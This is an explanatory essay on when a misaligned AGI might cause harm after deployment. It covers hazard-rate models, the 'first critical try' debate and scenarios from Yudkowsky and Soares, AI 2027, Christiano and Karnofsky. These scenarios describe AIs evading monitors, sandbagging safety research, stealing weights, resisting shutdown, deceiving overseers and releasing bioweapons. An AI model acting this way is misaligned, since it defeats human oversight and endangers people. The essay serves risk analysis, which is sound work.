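# Would a misaligned AGI do its damage soon after deployment? Timing of harm and the stakes for people alive today

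## What the question is: misalignment, deployment and the timing of harm

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI would be misaligned if it pursued aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how likely such a system is to cause a disaster. They also disagree about when the disaster would come, and one common argument for caution depends on the answer:

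1. A developer may deploy a misaligned AGI without knowing that it is misaligned.
2. The worst harm would come soon after deployment and would be hard or impossible to reverse.
3. So people now alive, and not only later generations, bear the risk of the deployment decisions of the next few years.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries more about misaligned systems that behave well enough for people to want to use them, whether for profit, for prestige or to keep up with a rival, than about systems that behave too badly to be useful, which few people would want. Testing may not distinguish these well-behaved systems from aligned ones. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use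 from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Most of the disagreement about timing concerns the middle step, which claims that the harm would come soon and would be hard to reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, accept both claims. They think humanity gets no second attempt after the "first critical try", the first time its survival depends on an AI's motives. Others deny that the harm would come soon, because they think a misaligned system would wait or would need years to acquire the means to do harm. People who expect slow adoption mainly deny that the harm would be hard to reverse, because they expect mistakes to surface while AI still has little influence. The speed of adoption is very uncertain. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the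 time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes under ten.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also records more thoroughly sceptical views, including that AI will never gain the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Anyone who holds the first view has no need to debate timing. Anyone who trusts monitoring has a reason to doubt that a misaligned system would be deployed, if the monitoring happens before deployment, or that its harm would be irreversible, if the monitoring happens afterwards.

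Someone can also accept all three steps and still reject caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people (a person-affecting view) and points out that 170,000 of them already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A successful AGI might save many of those still alive, so he finds that even a high risk is often worth taking. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds this abhorrent. His reply, *full speed ahead*, discusses his own chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him.

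Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years, so harm that arrived a decade after deployment would still reach most of them. But it would be less closely tied to any one decision, because many later decisions in that decade might avert it.

### Misalignment and deployment

Definitions of AGI vary, and some of the differences matter for timing. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reserves the term for systems that do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. Many other writers would call that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Disaster soon after AGI is easier to believe on the stronger definition, because a system that starts out far ahead of humanity needs no further gains in capability before it becomes dangerous.

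A system can be misaligned without concealing anything. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal during training, but nobody could have seen this while the coin stayed put. Such a system can pass its tests and do harm much later, when circumstances change, without having planned to wait.

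Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where an AI system leaves the laboratory or testing environment and gains real-world influence, even if that influence consists only of people following its instructions. He adds that deployment is often a process in which many separate decisions may each give a system somewhat more influence. His example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI opened first to a few users and then to others through an interface the company still controlled. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence.

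Release is a narrower term that means making a model available outside the developer, either as a service or as downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer can shut down a service but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

A developer can also use a model for its own work, often before any outsider has access. This is called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the AI company Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

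So the period in which a misaligned AGI could do damage may start well before its public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that centre on tests before public launch. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the consumer. The possibility of harm before launch also complicates proposals for a pause. Bostrom distinguishes the date when AGI could technically be deployed from the date when it is rolled out at scale, and imagines researchers using the interval to study the system under constraint. If the developer spent that interval running thousands of copies on its own research, the copies would be gaining influence throughout, and deployment in Carlsmith's sense would already have begun.

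### "Soon" as a claim about the hazard rate

Statisticians describe the timing of an event by its hazard rate: the chance per year that it occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Write h(t) for the hazard t years after deployment. The chance that the harm has occurred by year T is then

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The total risk depends on the area under the hazard curve, which plots the risk of harm over time after deployment. The curve's shape shows when harm is likely to occur, and "concentrated soon after deployment" means that most of the area lies near the start.

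Most views in the debate fit one of three patterns of hazard over time. The hazard may be very high for days or months after launch and then drop close to zero. It may peak some years later, because the system is at first too weak, too little used or too cautious to cause the most serious harm. Or there may be about the same small chance of disaster every year.

The near-term risk depends on how the total risk is spread over time. In an invented example where the total risk is 10 per cent over twenty years, the chance of disaster within the first two years might be 8 per cent if the hazard spikes early, close to zero if it peaks around the eighth year, and 1 per cent if it stays at about 0.5 per cent a year. How likely the harm is and how soon it would come are therefore separate questions, and people who disagree on both can agree about the near term. Someone who expects a 50 per cent risk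 over thirty years, at a steady hazard, would put the risk in the first year at about 2.3 per cent, nearly the same as someone who expects a total risk of 2 per cent, all of it in that year.

The hazard can fall without any system becoming safer. Suppose that one AGI design in ten is misaligned and that the misaligned ones always cause harm within a year. A harmless first year would be strong evidence that a given system was aligned, so the hazard for the second year would be lower. If misaligned systems wait longer before causing harm, a harmless first year is very weak evidence of alignment.

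The shapes correspond roughly to an older distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, and transition risks, which come from passing through a change and whose size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step risks"; "transition risk" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroid impact as an example of a state risk, since the chance of a collision grows with time. It names AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

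Bostrom builds his recent paper on this contrast. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The untreated disease is a state risk, and the operation is a transition risk. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence either kills everyone immediately, with some probability, or reduces mortality to a low constant level. The spike in risk is therefore instantaneous. He grants that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the argument's structure should carry over to more gradual cases.

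Whether it does carry over depends on what the gradual process looks like. If developers release a stronger model every few months, and each release brings a brief spike in risk, the risk over time will look close to a steady hazard. Surviving one launch would then tell us little about whether we would survive the next, and the series of transition risks would behave like a state risk for as long as it continued. If the danger instead comes from living for decades alongside systems whose aims are slightly wrong, there may be no single dangerous event to survive, as there is with an operation.

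### Four dates that may lie years apart

We still have to say which event a hazard curve measures. "When the harm comes" could refer to at least four dates: when the system is deployed, when it first acts on its misaligned aims, when the outcome becomes irreversible, and when people suffer.

Suppose that in 2028 a developer starts using a new model for its research. In 2030 staff let the model train its successors, and it begins to pass its aims on to them. By 2033 the successors run the payment systems, power grids and military logistics of several countries, and no government could remove them without collapsing. Nobody notices when this becomes true. Life stays comfortable until 2041, when the systems divert land and electricity to other uses and shortages begin.

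In this case, the AGI is deployed in 2028 and acts in 2030. The outcome becomes irreversible in 2033, and the suffering begins in 2041. Whether that is soon depends on the person. Someone aged 90 in 2028 would probably have lived out a normal life before the suffering began, while a ten-year-old would be 23. Anyone hoping to prevent the harm had only until 2033. The middle step of the argument for caution is best read as a claim about irreversibility, and its conclusion about living people as a claim about suffering. The years from 2030 to 2033 matter most for correction, because there is already something to detect and still time to act on it.

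In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should try to predict the point of no return, the day when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He thinks it could come years before a visible takeover, and that people might lose influence gradually rather than on a single day. In one of his examples, it comes before deployment. A powerful AGI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. Kokotajlo also quotes Ord, who compares this to climate change, where the effects can come long after the last chance to prevent them.

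On the fastest scenarios the distinction hardly matters, because all four dates fall within days or weeks of one another.

### Extinction, loss of control and recoverable damage

The timing of harm also depends on its size. Carlsmith separates three claims that looser discussions merge: that misaligned systems will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage; that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and that the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI takeover catastrophe" both for human extinction and for a world in which people survive without control of their future. The combined term is convenient for asking whether to fear a takeover, but less so for asking when the harm would occur. Extinction would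 harm everyone when it happened, whereas people might live under a loss of control for decades before it hurt them, or it might hurt only their descendants.

Loss of control may also lack a clear beginning. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control in general is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If so, the spike is a poor model for loss of control, though it might still fit extinction.

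Weaker systems can cause recoverable damage much earlier. Whether it stays recoverable depends on what people are trying to contain. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, as a capable misaligned system might. Pistillo and colleagues call loss of control "bounded" when an event could do great damage but people could still contain it, perhaps at great cost. They date the first series of such incidents to 2026, all of them from internal deployment, and report that misaligned agents have attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. Harm on this scale does not require a system that could defeat humanity, but extinction presumably does. That is a reason to expect extinction later in the history of AI, though it would not necessarily come long after the system that causes it is deployed.

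## The view that disaster would follow quickly and allow no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction to follow soon after the first system capable of causing it. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of superintelligence for two decades. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

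Bostrom made an earlier, more tentative version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead of everyone else to shape the future alone. Its great intelligence would not guarantee humane aims, he argued, and almost any other aims would give it a reason to take resources people need. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead considers whether such a risk is worth taking.

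The argument has four premises: AI quickly surpasses human ability, most goals give a system a reason to gain power, a system that can win has no reason to delay, and humans cannot try again if they lose.

### From human-level AI to a quick victory

Some evidence that AI would pass quickly through the human range comes from the board game Go. MIRI notes that within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and no access to human matches, and three days later it was far better than any person. Go is a favourable case because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, which isn't possible in medical research or diplomacy. MIRI also gives more general reasons to expect rapid progress. Transistors switch at least ten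 million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that is good at AI research could also help build its successor.

The premise about power concerns the motives of a system that works persistently towards some long-term outcome. For almost any such outcome, the system has a reason to avoid being shut down or retrained to pursue something else, because either would make the outcome less likely. It also has a reason to gather money, computing power and influence, which would make the outcome more likely. MIRI expects people to die because a superintelligence would have other uses for the energy and matter they depend on, and because people could build a second superintelligence with different aims.

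One objection draws on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. A superintelligence might therefore prefer to keep people as trading partners. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking than by trading, and points out that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. It seems less likely that an AI with modest or short-lived aims would gain more by taking. An AI that wanted only to finish the day's work, for example, would get little from conquering the world.

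In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says a misaligned system would stop cooperating once it fully expected to defeat its creators and saw little chance that another month of growing stronger would change its plan. He also guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Any of them might build a superintelligence with different aims, so a misaligned system that expected rivals would have a reason to act before they arrived, even if more preparation would otherwise help.

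Even a system that acted at once might need years to build factories and armies, so the argument also requires a faster way to win. In Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and persuades or bribes someone to mix the results. This produces microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but it expects a superintelligence to get around this by using very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and multiply much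 faster than anything on a human scale. Nobody has built machines like the ones Yudkowsky describes, so the idea that extinction might take only days rests on theory about what physics allows.

### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a fictional account of how an AI takeover might go. A company called Galvanic has trained a model named Sable, which thinks in strings of numbers instead of words and performs better the more machines it runs on. The company tests Sable by running it on 200,000 graphics processors for 16 hours to work on hard mathematics problems. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the time between the stages of the takeover.

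| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| The night of the test | Within an hour, Sable's thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer reliably recognise dangerous thoughts. Sable arranges its work so that the next round of training will pass its plans on to later copies. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract attention. |
| Days later | Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to coordinate, steal the model's weights and run a hidden copy on 2,000 processors. They also tamper with a smaller model, Sable-mini, before Galvanic releases it to the public. |
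| The next two months | Copies of Sable-mini earn and steal money, befriend isolated people and seek access to biological laboratories. |
| Three months after that | Sable turns to sabotaging rival developers, then designs a virus that causes 12 kinds of cancer about a month after a mild cold. The outbreak begins shortly afterwards. |
| Six months after the outbreak | A tenth of humanity is dead, and resistance to automation has disappeared. |
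| One to two years later | The cancers return. Humanoid robots replace the workers who die. |
| Three years after Sable left the laboratory | Sable comes to understand its own workings, rewrites itself again and again, and becomes superintelligent. |
| About a week later | It has microscopic factories that soon multiply across the planet. The remaining people die, perhaps only as a side effect, when the oceans boil. |

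The story unfolds more slowly than the argument might lead a reader to expect. Sable acts on its own aims before its release, but people start dying of the virus only about half a year afterwards, and superintelligence takes three years. At first, Sable has an alignment problem of its own and cannot safely improve itself, because further training might change its aims. It also has to wait because it needs people to keep the infrastructure running. The story is consistent with the premise that a system able to win has no reason to wait, but Sable spends most of the three years getting into that position. For some of that time, discovery might have made a difference, because police could in principle have found 2,000 processors and unplugged them.

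Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend the scenario's dates. They explain in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario is not a prediction and that many different paths lead to the same outcome. The book compares the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. The comparison does not show how soon disaster would follow, since a player who is sure to lose can still last for many moves.

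In *Book Review* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the technique that makes Sable much more capable overnight. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares invented it to get a story in which one AI suddenly turns from safe to dangerous, whereas he expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over years. Gradual progress would give developers time to catch and study misbehaving systems, although he suspects Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would waste it. AI in Context removed the technique from its video version of the story. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, as current models do, and the makers conclude that the danger need not depend on a major breakthrough. This answers the complaint about invented technology but leaves open whether Galvanic would have seen warning signs in an earlier, weaker model.

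### The first critical try

The premise that there would be no second attempt matters most to Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin*, he says the first critical try comes when a system is intelligent enough for misalignment to kill everyone. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems before then, but after that point a bad enough error leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks researchers would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

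Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker systems do not remove the difficulty, because a weak system and a strong one face different choices. A weak system that reasons well will conclude that a revolt would fail, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if a revolt would succeed. The book's website compares this to testing whether a colleague would be a safe dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town, where the residents could still beat him up and take the job away.

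Researchers could try to provoke the dangerous behaviour early, in a laboratory, while it is still harmless. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw every important problem, produced each one in weaker systems, and found solutions that still worked in stronger ones. He doubts anyone will manage all of this.

He restated the idea in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He complains that people in AI safety keep mistaking "you only get one try" for a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that earlier AIs can teach us nothing. He means that some projects can fail badly enough to end for good, even though they contain many smaller steps where mistakes do no lasting harm. For example, an entrepreneur can redesign a running shoe many times but usually gets only one attempt at the shoe company.

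### Viking 1 and the loss of the means of correction

Yudkowsky's main example is Viking 1, which NASA launched towards Mars in August 1975. Nobody could travel to Mars to repair the lander, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. It worked on the surface for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna turned away, and the lander could no longer receive commands, including one to undo the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

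NASA could use the radio link to correct many kinds of error, but not an error that broke the link itself. Yudkowsky compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. For AI, the equivalent of the link is people's ability to shut down, retrain or replace a system. While they have that ability, they can correct most mistakes. A mistake that destroys it may be permanent, even if it looked like routine maintenance at the time.

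The Viking 1 lander lost its link to Earth by accident, whereas a misaligned AI might cut its link to its operators deliberately, because correction would stop it from achieving its aims. But AI systems start out within reach because they run in buildings that people can enter, while the lander was out of reach from the day it left Earth. AI systems would become inaccessible only later, if copies escape to computers that nobody is watching or if people come to depend on them too heavily to turn them off.

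Carlsmith's comparison with an escaped virus describes this later loss of access better. A collapsed bridge does no further damage, and engineers can study the wreckage before they build the next one, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory keeps spreading and becomes harder to stop. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned, power-seeking system would be more like the virus. If so, there may be no single moment when correction becomes impossible. The developer might be able to contain the system in the first hour, but after a month even a coalition of governments might fail. The time available would depend on how quickly the system could find computers, money and human helpers.

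### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a position from which an agent or group would succeed in taking over if it tried. From then on, human survival depends on what the AIs choose to do rather than on what they are able to do. People might not notice when this happens. There may be no sharp threshold, since each new system might have only somewhat better odds of success than the last.

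He distinguishes four kinds of advantage according to which AIs would have to act and over what period. He does not forecast how long a takeover would take, but the definitions have some implications for its speed.

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other. Disaster requires only that this agent try, and it could follow as fast as the agent's methods allow.
- **Coordinated:** a group of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate. Disaster requires all of them to join in. The attack itself could be just as sudden, but the agents might first need time to reach an agreement, and people might discover them while they did.
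- **Short-term correlated:** many agents seek power within a relatively short period without coordinating, and their combined actions are enough to disempower humanity. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of another AI rebelling might set them all off. The disaster would then be quick, although the trigger might be years in coming.
- **Long-term correlated:** agents seek power independently over a relatively long period, and people fail to contain each incident before the next. This disaster would probably take months or years.

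MIRI's argument fits the unilateral kind most closely. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI ever has such an advantage. But defending against superintelligent hackers would probably require superintelligent defenders, and if the defenders joined the attackers, they might have a coordinated advantage. Yudkowsky predicts something like this in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. Carlsmith is less sure, because the agents might have no way to communicate without people noticing, and simpler tools that do not act as agents could do part of the defensive work.

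Long-term correlated failures are the easiest to correct. If one AI escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going. They would have much less chance to do so if the escapes were a few days apart. But even without a quick attack, a slow series of failures could end in permanent disempowerment.

### Whether survivable failures can teach enough

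Having only one attempt at something is not a reason to expect failure. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain deadly poison, but hardly anyone worries about it. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. The Moon landing, for example, worked because engineers had learned enough in similar conditions where less was at stake.

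The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI developers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error before any critical try. He has also accused Yudkowsky of alternating between the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try and the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, wrote in 2022 that talk of a first critical try understates what people can learn from non-critical ones. For example, an AI might attempt deception before it was good at it, and researchers could study the failed attempts.

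Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this. One commenter on *Irretrievability* gives the analogy of a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer whether it will bring in enough. NASA had learned from earlier probes and tested its equipment on the ground before it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it still lost contact with the probe just before arrival, probably because of an explosion after an unforeseen fuel leak.

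Marks returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment on the same post. He accepts that there will be critical tries, since every level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks preparation with weaker AIs could change that chance substantially. Researchers could use them to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do some of the safety work. The benefit would depend on how long people had with the weaker systems, how well they used that time and how closely those systems resembled the dangerous ones. He says Yudkowsky's essay did not change his mind, because it shows that a critical try can go wrong despite preparation but does not estimate how much preparation helps.

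The disagreement is then one of degree, and historical analogies can do little to settle it. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not always make earlier tests useless. An alignment researcher in the same discussion doubts that an AI could seem perfectly helpful as an assistant, a manager and then a mayor, and turn on people only when it had the chance to rule the world. He expects increasingly large failures along the way. If things still went badly, he says, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". The counterargument is that each failure would teach developers to catch systems that act too early, but their monitoring would face its first real test only when an AI could actually succeed in taking over.

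The researcher's expectation seems reasonable for the next several generations of AI, which will probably differ in how cautious and competent they are. It is less reassuring about the last step, because developers who had fixed every failure they saw would still not know whether they had removed the AI's bad aims or only its clumsy attempts to act on them.

Another critic objects to the word "first", arguing that the earliest general AI systems are too weak to disempower humanity, so developers will have aligned, or failed to align, many of them before a dangerous one arrives. On this view, the attempt to align the system that defeated humanity would be better described as the last try. This is a fair point about the number of earlier attempts, but people could recognise a last try only in hindsight, and it might still be the first in conditions where an AI could win.

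Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, treats "first" as a matter of degree. A launch into orbit is very much a first try if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere, but hardly one if ten identical capsules have already flown successfully. He expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next, and any of them might turn out misaligned. He would put the chance of success at about two in three if the only difficulties were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. Allowing also for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure on the companies' current plans at 80 or 90 per cent. These are rough personal judgements, and the tries might not be independent,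 since a method that worked on one generation could well work on the next. He also thinks developers can make a try less critical by adding layers of monitoring, or less of a first by testing in very realistic conditions.

### Why one chance need not come soon

Whether a failure allows a second attempt depends on what people can do afterward, which is a separate matter from how soon the failure happens. A faulty software update can crash computers around the world within minutes, but engineers can repair them over the following days. A disaster that unfolds slowly can still be permanent.

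Yudkowsky's own examples show that a project can allow only one chance without failing soon after it starts. NASA lost contact with Viking 1 more than seven years after launch. It lost the Mars Observer after 330 days, probably because vapour had been building up in the fuel lines for most of the flight. France began to build the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses, in 1929, and got no second attempt when Germany went around the main defences through the Ardennes forest eleven years later.

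Discussions of AI often merge the idea that disaster would come quickly with the idea that it would allow no second attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, sums up part of Yudkowsky's case as "Creating a powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone. No second chances." Yudkowsky believes both, but for different reasons. He expects a quick disaster because he thinks AI will improve fast, will act as soon as it can win and will have fast means of winning. Someone who rejects any of these can still agree that there would be no second attempt. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before it moved openly.

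The critical try also doesn't have to come when a particular system is deployed. An AGI might become able to take over only years after its deployment. It might also never become able to, in which case the critical try would come with a successor.

The length of the delay affects how likely humanity's one attempt is to succeed. A commenter on *The Problem* criticises MIRI for relying on very fast progress, and thinks that three years of work with near-human AGIs before superintelligence arrived would make it much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "We can hope so", but add that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course. They mention that better internet security and checks on synthetic DNA orders would have closed off some options for Sable,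 the AI in the book's story.

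## The view that the worst harm would come years after deployment

Some researchers share MIRI's fear of an AI takeover but doubt that it would come soon after the first dangerous system. They expect the worst harm to come after AI has become useful, then ordinary, then hard to do without. Some think AI systems would revolt once they ran much of the economy, the government and the armed forces. Others think people could lose control without a revolt, because each handover of work and authority to AI would seem sensible at the time.

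### A revolt by systems that society already depends on

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers an alternative to the stock image of a malicious AI that catches its creators by surprise. In Christiano's account, developers search through enormous numbers of candidate models in training and keep those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well in order to be deployed. After deployment, it would still have every reason to be useful, and might run a profitable service, give sound policy advice or help people feel happier.

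Influence-seeking systems would occasionally fail badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might resist attempts to switch it off. People could manage these failures as long as they could replace the misbehaving systems. Christiano thinks the incentives change once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. An influence-seeking system would then gain more from holding power after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

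Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems would go wrong in response to the shock. That would put other systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they would go wrong as well. The result might look much like any other breakdown of a complex society, except that the survivors would share the world with capable systems they could not get rid of. If Christiano is right, the timing of the disaster depends more on how fast society comes to depend on AI and when the next big shock arrives than on when a system is deployed.

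Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told a similar story in 2023 on his blog, Cold Takes. Developers penalise their AIs for stealing, and the AIs learn to steal only when nobody will find out. The number of known incidents falls, and people who want to press ahead cite this as proof of safety. AIs go on to manage companies' finances, help politicians write laws and develop military strategy. Later incidents are worse. AIs at a bank disable its security system so that other AIs can rob it. A party for AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated its members. Some people call for an immediate halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, the AI responsible already has much better successors. In the end AIs run everything, though Karnofsky leaves open whether they kill people or merely rule them.

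Neither story gives dates, and both depend on AI improving slowly enough for people to use it widely before it can take over. Christiano says that with fast enough progress, his expectations move closer to the stock image, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. Karnofsky also warns that events could move much faster than in his story. So the delay comes largely from an assumption about the speed of progress, and someone who expects a faster pace could accept everything else in both stories and still expect an early disaster.

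### The dates in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave dates in AI 2027, a scenario with two endings that they published in 2025. In the ending they found more plausible, a fictional company called OpenBrain is using a model named Agent-4 for its own research by September 2027. Agent-4 is misaligned and acts on its aims from the start. It holds back on alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to the company. OpenBrain's researchers soon notice warning signs. In October, a committee of managers and government officials reviews the circumstantial evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using the model. OpenBrain starts using the successor, Agent-5, internally in November. The narrator calls December "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

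OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after that chance has gone. The government brings the model into the armed forces, and by the end of the year factories under Agent-5's direction are building a million robots a month. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and their governments mistake the agreement for a peace treaty. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

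Agent-4's deployment comes about three months before the loss of control and nearly three years before the deaths, so whether the harm comes soon after deployment depends on which of the two is counted. An ordinary citizen would have had two prosperous years between the public release and the attack, and might have concluded, as most people in the story do, that the warnings of disaster were wrong. The scenario also illustrates METR's criticism of policies that centre on tests before public launch. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute isn't told about new models while OpenBrain is using them only internally.

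The AIs in the story delay the attack because waiting improves their odds. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still shut it down, so it gathers influence through ordinary politics. Consensus-1 could win easily by 2029 but still waits, because every gain in power makes success more certain. People also trust it more with each week that passes without incident. It attacks when the remaining humans get in the way of its factories.

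In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median, though readers often take the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm forecast. The group expects many of the same dynamics if the story began in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on takeoff speed than on the starting date. For example, three months pass between Agent-4's deployment and the loss of control, and by September 2027 OpenBrain's AIs are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If they sped up research much less, Agent-5 would arrive later, and the committee would have longer to reverse its vote.

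### Christiano's estimates from 2023

In 2023 Christiano published rough probabilities for several bad outcomes. He called them best guesses that changed from day to day and said they deserved half a significant figure, so they mainly show how one influential researcher divided up the risk at the time. In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
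|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build eventually does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Something else ruins the future, such as a permanent dystopia or an unwise commitment | 15% |
| **Total: irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

The first two rows add up to a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover, about a third of which comes from later systems. If the systems that people built did not take over, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance (7 out of the remaining 85) that their successors would. On these numbers, a developer who deployed the first powerful AI without disaster would have escaped most, but not all, of the takeover risk.

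Christiano also estimated the risk of mass death separately from the risk of takeover. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. His estimates imply that in about half of the cases where AI takes over, most people are still alive at the end of the decade. He thought AI systems might care about humans a little, perhaps enough to let them live, and that the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover.

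When a reader asked about the 7 per cent, he answered that almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, so none of this means he expects very late harm. He expected so much to change in that decade that a great deal could go wrong in little calendar time. But a ten-year window does not show whether the danger would come in the first month or the ninth year, and the window opens when human labour becomes obsolete, which could happen years after the first AGI goes into use.

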